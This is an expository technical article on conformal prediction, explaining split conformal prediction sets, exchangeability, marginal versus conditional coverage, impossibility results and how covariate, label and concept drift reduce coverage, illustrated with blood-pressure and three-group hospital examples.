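# Conditional coverage under distribution drift: why it fails in deployed predictors, and which tests can tell drift from noise

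## Prediction sets and the assumption behind their guarantee

Most machine-learning models output a single value, such as a cancer diagnosis from a biopsy or a predicted 14-point fall in a patient's blood pressure. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns this output into a prediction set, a range or list of values that contains the true one with a probability the user picks in advance, often 90%. It works with any model, even an inaccurate one. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) dates the method's earliest forms to papers that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and collaborators published in 1998 and 1999.

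Medical researchers have used the method. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) added prediction sets to the output of an AI system that grades prostate biopsies. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies the method to radiation doses in cancer treatment plans.

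The 90% coverage guarantee requires the cases a predictor is used on to be exchangeable with the cases used to calibrate the size of its prediction sets. Exchangeable roughly means that the order of the cases carries no information. This condition can fail, for example, when a hospital buys a new scanner.

### Building a prediction set

Suppose a doctor wants to give a patient a range for how far a drug will lower their blood pressure. The example comes from *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2020). Each case has features x (age, family history, symptoms) and an outcome y (the fall in pressure, in mmHg). Split conformal prediction, the version most common in practice, has five steps.

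1. Train a model on one batch of past patients. Any model will do.
2. Set aside a second batch of n patients with known outcomes, the calibration set. These patients play no part in the training.
3. Choose a score, a number that says how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction. For numerical outcomes the usual choice is the absolute error. Compute the score of every calibration patient.
4. Choose a tolerated miss rate α, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take the one in place ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉ as the threshold. The half-brackets mean "round up".
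5. For a new patient, output every value of y whose score would be no larger than the threshold. With the absolute error, that is the model's prediction plus or minus the threshold.

Here are ten invented calibration scores, in mmHg: 4, 12, 1, 8, 3, 17, 6, 2, 9, 5. With a target of 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and (1 − α)(n + 1) is 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which rounds up to 9. The sorted list runs 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 17, so the threshold is the ninth score, 12. If the model predicts a fall of 14 for the new patient, the prediction set runs from 2 to 26.

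The formula uses n + 1 because the new patient's score makes eleven. Using n would select the eighth-smallest of the ten existing scores, since eight is 80% of ten, but that score would cover the new patient's only 8 times in 11, or 73% of the time.

At 90% the same rule gives place 10, so the threshold is the largest score, 17, and the range widens to between −3 and 31. At 95% it gives place 11, but there are only ten scores. The convention is then to set the threshold to infinity and output every possible number, which meets the guarantee but is useless. A 95% set of finite size requires at least nineteen calibration patients.

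Other scores give sets of other shapes. If the score is the absolute error divided by an estimate of how noisy outcomes are for similar patients, the range is wider for patients whose estimated noise is higher. For a diagnosis, the score can be minus the probability that the model gives to a label, and the set then contains every label with a high enough probability. A poor model or a poorly chosen score makes the sets larger but doesn't lower their coverage.

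The method guarantees marginal coverage, meaning that the set contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α. This probability is an average over all patients, so conditional coverage, the same probability for patients with given features, can be much lower. Marginal coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, so an unlucky calibration set can leave a predictor somewhat below its target for as long as it stays in use, even without drift.

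### What exchangeability means

A list of random cases is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution as the original. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable because their joint probability is the product p(z₁) × p(z₂) × … × p(zₙ), which does not depend on the order of its factors.

The guarantee does not require independence, though. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of Pólya's urn, which starts with one white and one black marble. After each random draw, two marbles of the drawn colour go back in. The draws are dependent, because each one makes its own colour more likely next time. But the probability of white, white, black is 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, the probability of white, black, white is 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/12, and that of black, white, white is also 1/12. A sequence's probability depends only on the number of each colour,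 so the draws are exchangeable.

A sequence with a trend is not exchangeable. If patients' outcomes get steadily worse over the years, a list with the worst outcomes at the end is more likely than the same list reversed.

### Why the sets cover

The proof is mostly counting. It is adapted from one that *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) uses for a more general method. Let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new case with its true outcome. Let k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, and assume k ≤ n, because otherwise the prediction set contains every possible outcome and cannot miss. A score is "strange" if it is larger than the k-th smallest of all n + 1 scores, including the new one.

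1. The prediction set misses the truth exactly when Sₙ₊₁ is strange. A miss means that Sₙ₊₁ exceeds the k-th smallest calibration score. Adding so large a number to the sorted list leaves its first k places as they were, so Sₙ₊₁ also exceeds the k-th smallest of the longer list. If there is no miss, Sₙ₊₁ lands among the k smallest and is not strange.
2. At most n + 1 − k of the scores can be strange. Because of how the rule sets k, that is at most α(n + 1).
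3. All n + 1 scores have the same probability of being strange. *Exchangeability enters here.* Reordering the scores does not change their joint distribution, and it does not change which values count as strange, so the last position is no likelier to hold a strange score than any other.
4. The probability of a miss is therefore the average of n + 1 equal probabilities. That average is the expected number of strange scores divided by n + 1, which is at most α.

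In the blood-pressure example k is 9, so at most two of the eleven scores can be strange, and the probability that the new patient's score is one of them is at most 2/11, about 18%. The argument does not depend on how good the model is. If no two scores tie, coverage is exactly k/(n + 1), which is at most 1/(n + 1) above the target. With a thousand calibration cases, the excess is at most a tenth of a percentage point.

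The assumption is about cases, but it carries over to the scores in line 3 because the same fixed scoring rule is applied to the calibration cases and the new case. The rule is no longer fixed in this sense if an analyst trains two models and keeps the one with the smaller error on the calibration set. The chosen model suits the calibration cases slightly better than the new case, and Angelopoulos and colleagues point out that the guarantee then no longer holds, even if the data are exchangeable.

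Full conformal prediction, the older version of the method, has no separate calibration set, so it needs a second condition. For each candidate outcome y, it adds the pair (new patient's x, y) to the data, retrains the model on all the data, scores every case, and keeps y if the new case's score is not unusual among all the scores. Because every case influences the model, the scores remain exchangeable only if the training algorithm treats its data points symmetrically, so that shuffling the training data would give the same model. Least squares does this, but an algorithm that gives recent patients more weight does not, and people often want such an algorithm because they suspect drift. Training that visits the data in random order still qualifies, since shuffling the data leaves the distribution of the resulting models unchanged. The split version meets the condition automatically because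 the model is trained before calibration begins.

### The same ranks as a p-value

Instead of comparing a new score with a threshold, one can report its rank. The conformal p-value of a candidate outcome y is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the score of y) / (n + 1).

A small p(y) means that y would make the new patient look unusual compared with the calibration patients. The prediction set contains exactly the values y with p(y) greater than α. In the example, a fall of 24 mmHg has score 10. Two calibration scores are at least that large, so the p-value is 3/11, or 0.27, and 24 belongs to the 80% set. A fall of 27 mmHg has score 13 and p-value 2/11, or 0.18, so it is excluded.

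At the true outcome, and with no ties, the p-value is equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1), …, 1. This is line 3 of the proof in another form. The steps between those values cause the slight overcoverage, and a random number can smooth them away. Draw ξ uniformly between 0 and 1 and use

p(y, ξ) = (number of scores larger than the score of y + ξ × number of scores equal to it) / (n + 1),

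where both counts run over all n + 1 scores, including the new one. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that at the true outcome this randomised p-value is exactly uniform between 0 and 1, with or without ties, and that coverage is then exactly 1 − α. In the example, a true outcome whose score ranks third from the top now belongs to the set with probability 0.8 instead of always, and coverage drops from 9/11 to 80%.

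Few doctors would want this refinement for a single patient, since it makes the range depend on a random draw. It matters more for monitoring, because a long run of p-values that is visibly not uniform is evidence against exchangeability. Conformal test martingales are bets that such a run will appear.

### Three ways for the data to change

Drift is any change after deployment, sudden or gradual, in the distribution that generates the data. The joint distribution of features x and outcomes y can be factored as p(x) × p(y given x) or as p(y) × p(x given y), and drift is usually classified by which factor changed.

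**Covariate shift** is a change in which inputs occur, p(x), while p(y given x) stays the same. Olsson and colleagues came close to isolating one. They trained their system only on images from one make of scanner, then tested it on 449 biopsy slides that they had digitised on both that make and another. The prediction sets were valid on images from the familiar scanner. On images from the other scanner, they left out the correct diagnosis more often than the tolerated rate at every level tested, even though the tissue and diagnoses were the same. Strictly, this is covariate shift only if a given image has the same probability of cancer whichever scanner produced it. That seems reasonable, but the experiment did not check it.

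Line 3 fails because scores from the new scanner tend to be larger than the calibration scores, so the new case is more likely than the calibration cases to be strange. Even when the images are familiar, the threshold is also too low if patients who are harder to predict become more common.

**Label shift** is a change in how common each outcome is, p(y), while p(x given y) stays the same. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia detector trained on X-rays in August, when 0.1% of the patients have the disease. In January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, but more people have it. Line 3 fails again, this time because the new patient is more likely than a calibration patient to have pneumonia. If the model scores pneumonia cases badly, which can easily happen when it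 has seen so few, the new patient's score is more likely to be unusual.

Label shift also changes the probability of pneumonia for a given X-ray. Suppose a certain shadow appears in 80% of people with pneumonia and 5% of people without it (invented figures). If 0.1% of patients have pneumonia, a patient with the shadow has a 1.6% chance of having it. If 5% of patients have pneumonia, the chance is 46%.

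**Concept shift** is a change in the relation of outcome to input, p(y given x). That definition would also cover the pneumonia season. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) avoids the overlap by defining concept shift separately for each direction of causation. Where inputs cause outcomes, it means that p(y given x) changes and p(x) does not. Where outcomes cause inputs, as diseases cause symptoms, it means that p(x given y) changes and p(y) does not. The survey's example is a patchy haze on chest X-rays, known as ground-glass opacity, that doctors might have labelled bacterial pneumonia before 2020 and COVID-19 pneumonia afterwards. The new patient's image could be identical to one in the calibration set. But the score compares the prediction with the true outcome, which is now different, so line 3 fails here as well.

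All three kinds of shift break the same line of the argument. The other three lines still hold because they are only counting and arithmetic. Barber and colleagues demonstrate this effect of shift with 3,444 records of electricity use in Australia over two and a half years. With a 90% target, full conformal prediction around a least-squares model covered 85.2% of the outcomes when the records were in time order. When they shuffled the same records at random, which makes any list exchangeable, coverage was 89.9%.

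Outside such experiments, different kinds of shift usually occur together. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) studies models that use data from wearable glucose sensors to predict risk. The device, the wearer's habits and the wearer's body can all change, and these changes can affect both the inputs and their relation to the outcome.

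Not every shift reduces coverage, because line 3 needs only the scores to be exchangeable. If the drift affects only features that the model ignores and that are unrelated to the outcome, the score distribution and the coverage stay the same. If the new cases are easier to predict than the old ones, the scores shrink and coverage goes up.

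## Coverage on average and coverage for each case

Even if the data never change, ranges with a 90% guarantee can be wrong much more often for some patients than for others. In the blood-pressure example, Barber and colleagues point out that a doctor's 95% ranges could be wrong for every patient under 25, as long as the ranges for older patients are right often enough to keep the average at 95%. If the ranges are always right for older patients, this is possible when at most 5% of patients are under 25.

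### Four kinds of coverage

Let C(X) be the prediction set for a new case with features X, and let Y be its true outcome. Then:

- marginal coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X)), an average over all cases;
- group coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X ∈ G), an average over the cases in a group G, such as women over 65;
- conditional coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | X = x), for cases with exactly the features x;
- training-conditional coverage is P(Y ∈ C(X) | D), where D is the data that went into training and calibration.

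A method guarantees marginal coverage at level 1 − α if its prediction set contains the true outcome with probability at least 1 − α under every possible data distribution. It guarantees conditional coverage if, under every such distribution, this probability given x is at least 1 − α for all x outside a set of probability zero. Conditional coverage implies coverage in every group, but marginal coverage implies neither.

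Training-conditional coverage concerns the risk of an unlucky calibration set. Unlike the other three, it holds the hospital's own data fixed and averages only over patients. Vovk (2012) showed in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* that split conformal prediction very probably keeps this coverage close to the target if the calibration set is large. Full conformal prediction has no such guarantee, because Bian and Barber (2023) proved in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference* that for any distribution with continuous features, some training algorithm makes full conformal prediction fail. With a 90% target and enough data, about 10% of training sets lead to a predictor that nearly always misses. The other 90% compensate, so marginal coverage is still 90%.

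Even perfect training-conditional coverage is an average over patients, so it is compatible with frequent misses in one group.

### An example with three groups

Suppose a hospital's patients belong to three groups, and the model's errors in each group follow a normal distribution centred on zero. The errors in group C are twice as spread out as those in the other two. The score is the absolute error. With a very large calibration set and a 90% target, split conformal prediction sets the threshold at 2.0, since 90% of all scores are below that.

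| Group | Share of cases | Standard deviation of errors | Coverage with threshold 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 1 | 95.4% |
| B | 20% | 1 | 95.4% |
| C | 20% | 2 | 68.3% |
| All | 100% | | 90.0% |

A threshold of 2.0 is two standard deviations in groups A and B but only one in group C. Group C has a fifth of the patients but nearly two-thirds of the misses. The prediction sets for A and B are wider than they need to be, because a threshold of 1.64 would cover 90% of their outcomes. Coverage is uneven even though nothing has drifted and the calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable.

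Coverage can also be uneven when the noise is the same for everyone. *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (Lei and Wasserman, 2012) gives an example in which x and y are independent standard normal variables, so x doesn't help predict y. The sensible 90% set is −1.64 to 1.64 for every x. But a method that selects the smallest region containing 90% of the points (x, y) produces a disc of radius 2.15 around the origin. Its marginal coverage is exactly 90%, but its coverage varies with x. At x = 0, the range is ±2.15, which covers 97% of outcomes. At x = 2, the range is only ±0.78, which covers 56%, and beyond x = 2.15 the prediction set is empty.

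In the three-group example, the hospital can solve the problem with a better score, the error divided by the standard deviation of the patient's group. The threshold then becomes 1.64 and coverage is 90% in all three groups. This works only if the standard deviations are right, and the conformal guarantee can't be used to check them because it holds on average even when they are wrong.

### Why no useful method can guarantee conditional coverage

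Vovk and Lei and Wasserman proved closely related versions of an impossibility result. It has three premises.

1. The guarantee must hold for every distribution of the data. The method may not assume, for instance, that similar patients have similar outcomes.
2. The method sees a finite number n of independent cases from that distribution.
3. The features x are not an "atom", a value that has a positive probability of occurring. Continuous measurements have no atoms, since two patients never match to the last decimal place.

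Under these premises, if a method guarantees conditional coverage of 1 − α for a numerical outcome, its prediction set has infinite length with probability at least 1 − α at almost every such x. If the outcome is a diagnosis, the set must include each possible diagnosis with probability at least 1 − α. With ten possible diagnoses and a 90% target, the set contains at least nine on average.

With some technicalities left out, the argument for numerical outcomes starts with a distribution P, an arbitrarily large length L and a method with a 90% guarantee.

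1. Construct a second distribution Q. It is the same as P except in a tiny region around x, where the outcome is equally likely to be anywhere in an interval of length 1,000 × L.
2. Make the region so small that the calibration cases will almost certainly miss it. If a case falls in the region with a probability of one in a million and n is 1,000, the chance that any calibration case does so is at most 0.1%. Data from P and data from Q then look alike, so the method produces nearly the same prediction sets at x.
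3. Under Q, the method must still cover 90% of the outcomes at x. A set no longer than L covers at most 0.1% of them. So the set has to be longer than L at least 89.9% of the time.
4. Because the data look alike, the set is also longer than L at least 89.8% of the time under P.

Shrinking the region and lengthening the interval brings the last figure arbitrarily close to 90%. Since L was arbitrary, the length is infinite with probability at least 90%. This happens even if P is smooth, because the data cannot rule out a Q that looks the same. One procedure that meets the guarantee outputs the set of all possible numbers with probability 90% and the empty set otherwise, without using the data.

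The result no longer applies if any of the premises is dropped. Vovk notes that if x is an atom, a method can calibrate on only the cases whose features match x exactly. In the three-group example, if the group is the only feature on record, all three of its values are atoms and the hospital can guarantee conditional coverage. An assumption about the distribution can also make conditional coverage possible, and Vovk cites a method that works if the data follow a linear model with normal errors. Lei and Wasserman drop the requirement that conditional coverage hold at finite n. Their procedure approaches conditional coverage as n grows, provided that the distribution of outcomes changes smoothly with x. At any finite n it guarantees only marginal coverage and coverage within broad bins of x.

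### Every group above a minimum size

A hospital might accept a weaker guarantee than conditional coverage. Barber and colleagues consider guaranteeing coverage of at least 1 − α for every group that makes up at least a fraction δ of the population. With δ = 0.1, the doctor's ranges could fall short of that coverage for a rare kind of patient, but not for any group that includes at least a tenth of all patients.

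Running ordinary conformal prediction with a miss rate of αδ instead of α achieves this trivially. If the probability of a miss in the whole population is at most αδ, then the probability that a case is both in the group and missed is also at most αδ. The group has a probability of at least δ, so the miss rate within it is at most αδ/δ = α. For 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, this method needs 99.5% marginal coverage.

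In the three-group example, 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least 20% of cases requires 98% marginal coverage, which raises the threshold to about 3.32 and makes every prediction set two-thirds wider. Coverage rises to 90% in C, but to 99.9% in A and B.

Barber and colleagues proved that if the features have no atoms, no method does essentially better. Let L(a) be the shortest average length that prediction sets with marginal coverage a could have if their designer knew the distribution exactly. Any method with the guarantee produces sets with an average length of at least

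the smallest value, over c between 0 and 1, of (1 − α)/(1 − cα) × L(1 − cαδ).

At c = 1 this is L(1 − αδ), the ideal length for the trivial solution. Smaller values of c correspond to a variant that usually outputs a wider set and otherwise outputs an empty one, which occasionally makes the average length shorter.

The reason is that "every group" can include one that contains all the method's misses. When no two patients have the same features, we cannot tell from a finite sample whether outcomes are noisy or are completely but erratically determined by x. If x does determine the outcome, there is a group made up of exactly the patients whose outcomes the method misses, plus enough others to reach the fraction δ. With 90% marginal coverage, a group of 20% of patients could contain all the misses, and its coverage would then be 50%. Lowering that group's miss rate to 10% would require reducing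 misses in the whole population to 2%.

Few people would want protection for such a group, so Barber and colleagues also consider a restricted collection of groups, such as all balls in feature space, each made up of patients similar to some central patient. Whether useful prediction sets are possible depends on the collection's VC dimension, the largest number of points that its groups can divide up in every possible way. For balls, it is the number of features plus one. If the dimension is far below δn/log²n, useful prediction sets are possible. If it is at least 2n + 2, and the guarantee has to hold for all exchangeable data, no method can do better than the trivial solution. This second result also requires that the groups can divide up almost every set of 2n + 2 points in every possible way, which is true of balls. With ten features, the dimension for balls is 11. At δ = 0.1, δn/log²n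 is only about 7 for 5,000 calibration cases and about 520 for a million, so balls meet the first condition only if the calibration set is very large.

For a restricted collection of groups, they propose finding every group that contains the new patient and enough calibration cases, calculating a separate threshold for each, and using the largest. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Conformal Prediction with Conditional Guarantees*, object that this can be infeasible to compute and can produce far wider sets than necessary.

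### Separate calibration for separate groups

If the groups don't overlap and the hospital has chosen them in advance, there is a much simpler solution: calibrate each one separately. Vovk proved that this guarantees coverage of at least 1 − α in every group, and that the only assumption it needs is exchangeability. The conformal p-value is the same as before except that both counts run only over calibration cases in the new case's group:

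p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores in the group at least as large as the score of y) / (1 + number of calibration cases in the group).

In the three-group example, the thresholds become 1.64 in A and B and 3.29 in C, and coverage is 90% in each group. The average width of the prediction sets falls from 4.00 to 3.95 because the narrower sets in A and B outweigh the wider sets in C.

The groups can also depend on the outcome. One of Vovk's examples is a spam filter, where marking a real email as spam does more harm than letting spam through. Calibrating spam and real email separately allows a different error rate for each. For a candidate label y, the method compares the score with the scores of calibration cases that have that label.

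The drawback is that each group needs its own calibration cases. With 1,000 cases in total, groups B and C have about 200 each, which is plenty, but a hospital that splits its patients by age, sex, diagnosis and scanner will soon have groups of five. At 90% coverage, a group with fewer than nine calibration cases gets an infinite prediction set.

The guarantee also holds only for the groups used in calibration. Suppose the hospital records patients' sex but not whether they belong to A, B or C, and that each group is half male and half female. Calibrating by sex gives 90% coverage for both men and women, but both thresholds are still 2.0, and coverage in C is still 68.3%.

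### Overlapping groups and other functions

Separate calibration doesn't work for groups that overlap, such as women and people over 65. Gibbs and colleagues solve this with a different description of conditional coverage. A prediction set has conditional coverage of exactly 1 − α for almost every x if and only if

E[f(X) × (I − (1 − α))] = 0 for every function f,

where I is 1 if the set contains the true outcome and 0 if it does not. The function f acts as a weight on cases. If f is 1 for everyone, the equation is marginal coverage. If f is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the equation is group coverage. It is impossible to satisfy the equation for all functions at once, so Gibbs and colleagues ask the user to choose a smaller class F. A non-negative f can also stand for a covariate shift, with the weights showing which inputs become more common.

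Their method replaces the single threshold with a function g(x) from the class F. It uses the "pinball loss", which for 90% coverage charges 0.9 for each unit by which a score exceeds its threshold and 0.1 for each unit by which it falls short. For a new patient, the method works like this:

1. Take a candidate outcome y and compute its score.
2. Add that score to the n calibration scores, and find the g in F with the smallest total pinball loss over all n + 1.
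3. Include y in the prediction set if its score is at most g(x).

Repeating this for every y would take too long, but Gibbs and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm. If F contains only constants, the procedure is the same as split conformal prediction.

The method works because minimizing the loss puts nine scores below a constant threshold for every one above it. Raising the threshold slightly increases the loss by 0.1 times the change for each score below it and reduces the loss by 0.9 times the change for each score above it, and at the minimum these effects must balance. If F lets g move up or down separately in each group, the same balance holds in each group, even if the groups overlap. The fit includes the new case and treats it like all the others, so by exchangeability its score is no more likely than theirs to be above the threshold.

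The balance is not quite exact, because some scores can lie precisely on the fitted threshold. If F has d adjustable parameters, the cases are independent draws from one distribution, and the scores have a continuous distribution at each x, then for every f in F

|E[f(X) × (I − (1 − α))]| ≤ d/(n + 1) × E[the largest |f(Xᵢ)| among the n + 1 cases].

For a list of K groups, coverage in group G is at least 1 − α and at most

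1 − α + K / ((n + 1) × P(X ∈ G)).

The lower limit holds even if the scores are not continuous. In the three-group example with 1,000 calibration cases, the upper limit for C is 1.5 percentage points above the target. With twenty groups, each containing 5% of patients, the upper limit could be 40 points above the 90% target, which is more than 100% and so doesn't restrict coverage. The sets would still have at least 90% coverage in each group, but they might be much too wide. A randomized version of the method has exactly 1 − α coverage in every group.

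Gibbs and colleagues ran simulations in which they fitted g once to the calibration scores, leaving out the new case. With 10 or 20 calibration cases per parameter, this covered noticeably less than the target, while their own method stayed close to 90%.

The class F can't be too rich. With as many parameters as cases, g can fit every score exactly, and the prediction set then contains every possible outcome. Richer classes need a penalty on complicated functions, and the penalty moves coverage away from the target. Gibbs and colleagues can estimate the size of this gap for each f, but they can no longer guarantee coverage of 1 − α.

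### Groups that depend on the outcome

Bairaktari, Wu and Wu (2025), in *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction*, allow overlapping groups that depend on both the features and the outcome, such as toxic online comments that mention religion. Membership can also be a matter of probability. If a hospital doesn't know whether a patient belongs to group C, but can estimate the chance from other information, that chance can serve as the weight. (The name is a play on "Mondrian conformal prediction", the usual term for separate calibration, after Mondrian's grids of rectangles. Kandinsky painted overlapping circles.)

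Their main method fits the threshold function once instead of refitting it for each new patient. It also has a training-conditional guarantee. With probability at least 1 − η over the calibration data, coverage in every one of the K groups differs from 1 − α by at most

(1/P(G)) × (c√(K/n) + K/n + max(α, 1 − α) × √(2 ln(4/η)/n)),

where c is a constant that the theorem does not specify. The assumptions are independent cases from one distribution and scores that are continuous once one knows the group memberships, which a little random noise can ensure. When membership is a matter of probability, the theory also takes the probabilities as known.

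The error shrinks with n at the fastest rate any method can achieve, at least for groups that depend only on features. But the bound is loose at the sample sizes many users have. For group C, at 95% confidence, the last term alone is 42 percentage points with 1,000 calibration cases and about 4 with 100,000.

The method did better in experiments than the bound suggests. Bairaktari and colleagues predicted people's incomes in 31 US states without telling the predictor which state each test person lived in. With 4,000 calibration cases per state, average coverage in each state was closer to the target than with the alternatives they tried. However, the gap between the best- and worst-covered states grew as they added states. On toxic comments, with 16 overlapping groups, the method was the most accurate when it had more than about 500 calibration cases per group. With 250, calibrating toxic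 and non-toxic comments separately worked better.

### Limiting how uneven coverage can be

A user who has no list of groups can instead limit the variation in coverage. Lee and Ren (2025), in *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control*, treat the miss rate as a function of x and try to keep its L^k norm small. They calculate this norm by raising the miss rate to the power k, averaging over cases, and taking the k-th root. At k = 1 the norm is the average miss rate, so keeping it below α is the same as marginal coverage. As k grows, high miss rates count for more, and in the limit the requirement becomes conditional coverage.

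Even k = 2 is generally unachievable for exact values of x, because estimating a squared miss rate takes two outcomes at the same x and continuous data supply only one. Lee and Ren therefore average the miss rate over neighbourhoods. They draw random neighbourhoods, assign two calibration cases to each, and measure how often both cases fall inside and both are misses. Because the two cases are independent, this estimates the square of the local miss rate. They then choose the smallest threshold that keeps the average square below α², after a small correction. The guarantee holds for any distribution, given independent cases and bounded weights, but the method uses only an estimate of the neighbourhood's probability, computed from the training data.

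With α = 0.1 and k = 2, at most 25% of neighbourhoods can have a miss rate of 20% or more, but the user doesn't learn which ones. At k = 3, the limit is 12.5%.

We can apply this to the three-group example by treating each group as a neighbourhood and drawing groups in proportion to their size. With a threshold of 2.0, the average miss rate is 10%, but the L² norm is 14.8%. Reducing the norm to 10% requires a threshold of about 2.44, which gives 78% coverage in C and 98.5% in A and B. The higher threshold improves coverage in C but also enlarges the prediction sets in A and B, because the method still uses one threshold for everyone. A score that adjusts for noise would help more here. Lee and Ren report that when ordinary conformal prediction already has good conditional coverage, their method produces prediction sets of about the same size.

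### Where the gap comes from

Min, Peng and Zou (2026), in *A unified theory of conditional coverage in conformal prediction with applications*, offer a way to compare methods that aim at conditional coverage. They prove that the gap between conditional coverage and the target is at most a constant times the sum of three errors:

- score-estimation error, because the score in use differs from the ideal one it is meant to approximate;
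- calibration error, because the calibration set is finite;
- mismatch error, because the right threshold for this x differs from the one that calibration aims at.

In the three-group example with an unlimited calibration set, the score is fixed and the calibration error is zero. All that remains is mismatch. Group C needs a threshold of 3.29 and gets 2.0, and no amount of extra data will change that. (Strictly, the theorem assumes bounded scores, which normal errors are not, but cutting off their extreme tails would make almost no difference.)

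Some methods reduce the mismatch by giving more weight to calibration cases near the new one. Min and colleagues derive an error bound for these methods of order 1/√(nhᵈ) + h, ignoring logarithms, where n is the number of calibration cases, h the width of the neighbourhood and d the number of features. If h is too small, there are too few cases nearby, and if it is too large, the neighbourhood includes patients who are too different. With the best choice of h, the bound shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(d+2)). Halving it therefore takes 8 times as much data with one feature and 4,096 times as much with ten.

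Other methods remove the mismatch by building a better score from a model of how outcomes vary with x. Their error is of order 1/√n plus the model's error. These methods avoid the rapid growth in required calibration data, but coverage for an individual patient then depends on the model's accuracy, and conformal prediction was supposed to protect against that dependence.

The theory assumes that cases are independent and come from one distribution. It also assumes that the score converges to a fixed target as data accumulate, that the score does not depend too much on any single case, and that score distributions have no sharp jumps. The bound's constants and the mismatch error depend on the unknown distribution and can be large, so the bound doesn't contradict the impossibility result. For the same reason, a hospital can't use the bound to calculate how far coverage for a particular patient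 might be from 90%.

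## What drift does to coverage

A predictor with uneven coverage can meet its 90% target for years, as long as the mix of patients and the relation between inputs and outcomes stay as they were at calibration. Drift can change either or both, and the two changes affect coverage differently.

### Splitting the change in two

Let c(x) be the conditional coverage before the drift and c′(x) the conditional coverage afterwards. The threshold stays the same, and the calibration set is so large that chance variation in it doesn't matter. Let p(x) be the share of cases with features x before the drift and q(x) the share afterwards. Marginal coverage is the sum of p(x)c(x) before the drift and the sum of q(x)c′(x) after it. Now add and subtract the sum of q(x)c(x), which is the coverage that the new inputs would have if outcomes still behaved in the old way:

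change in marginal coverage = Σ (q(x) − p(x)) × c(x) + Σ q(x) × (c′(x) − c(x)).

With continuous features, the sums become integrals. We call the left sum the input term and the right sum the outcome term.

The input term is the effect of covariate shift. The differences q(x) − p(x) add up to zero, so covariate shift can change marginal coverage only if c(x) already varies with x. Marginal coverage falls if the cases that become more common tend to have below-average coverage, and it rises if they tend to have above-average coverage. If 30% of the caseload moves from some kinds of patient to others, the input term can raise or lower marginal coverage by at most 30% of the difference between the best and the worst conditional coverage.

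The outcome term is the effect of concept shift. It depends on how much conditional coverage changes for the patients the hospital now sees, and it can be large even if coverage was equal across patients before the drift.

The split has two weaknesses. If inputs and outcomes change together, the size of each term depends on which change is counted first. If the new patients include a kind never seen before, no old data can show what c(x) was for them.

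The same calculation works with outcomes y in place of features x. Label shift can then change overall coverage when coverage differs between diagnoses, and a separate term captures the effect of any change in the features of patients with a given diagnosis.

### Even coverage and covariate shift

The formula shows that perfectly even coverage survives any covariate shift. The converse is also true, and Gibbs and colleagues build their method on this equivalence. They describe a covariate shift by a non-negative function f that "tilts" the inputs, so that the new share of cases with features x is

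q(x) = p(x) × f(x) / E[f(X)].

Coverage after the shift is the average of c(x) with these new shares, or E[f(X)c(X)] / E[f(X)]. It equals 1 − α exactly when E[f(X) × (I − (1 − α))] = 0, with I again marking whether the set contains the truth. That is the earlier condition for exact conditional coverage, applied to a single f. The equivalence has two directions:

1. If c(x) is 1 − α for almost every x, then any weighted average of c(x) is also 1 − α, so coverage is exact under every tilt.
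2. If c(x) is below 1 − α for some group of patients with positive probability, let f be 1 for those patients and 0 for everyone else. The tilted population consists only of them, and its coverage is below 1 − α. The same argument works for patients with coverage above 1 − α.

The condition for conditional coverage also includes functions with negative values, which don't describe a shift. Each of these is the difference of two non-negative functions, so including them adds no further requirement.

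The impossibility result for conditional coverage therefore applies to drift as well. Under the same premises, no useful method can guarantee its coverage under every covariate shift, but a method can protect against a narrower set of shifts. Reweighting the calibration scores, as *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (2019) proposes, protects against one shift that the user knows or can estimate. The method of Gibbs and colleagues protects against every shift defined by a non-negative f in a class the user chooses. In one simulation with a single feature, they built the class from five bell-shaped tilts, each favouring a different range of the feature. Ordinary split conformal prediction missed its coverage target under the two tilts they plotted, while their method met it under both and without any shift.

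A tilt can only change how common existing inputs are, so the equivalence doesn't apply when, for example, a hospital buys a scanner whose images look like none in the calibration set.

### Three drifts in one hospital

In the three-group example, A, B and C make up 60%, 20% and 20% of patients, their errors have standard deviations of 1, 1 and 2, and everyone gets the same threshold of 2.0. The table shows how three drifts change coverage if the hospital keeps that threshold.

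| | A | B | C | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any drift | 95.4% | 95.4% | 68.3% | 90.0% |
| C grows to 50% of patients | 95.4% | 95.4% | 68.3% | 81.9% |
| Errors shrink in A and B and grow in C | 98.1% | 98.1% | 57.6% | 90.0% |
| B and C exchange error sizes | 95.4% | 68.3% | 95.4% | 90.0% |

Suppose C grows from 20% to 50% of patients, perhaps because a nearby clinic closes, and A and B share the other half in the same proportion as before. This is pure covariate shift. Coverage within each group stays the same, but 30% of the caseload has moved from A and B, where combined coverage is 95.4%, to C, where it is 68.3%. The input term is 0.3 × (68.3 − 95.4), or about −8 percentage points. Misses become almost twice as common, though the predictor is as good as before for any given patient.

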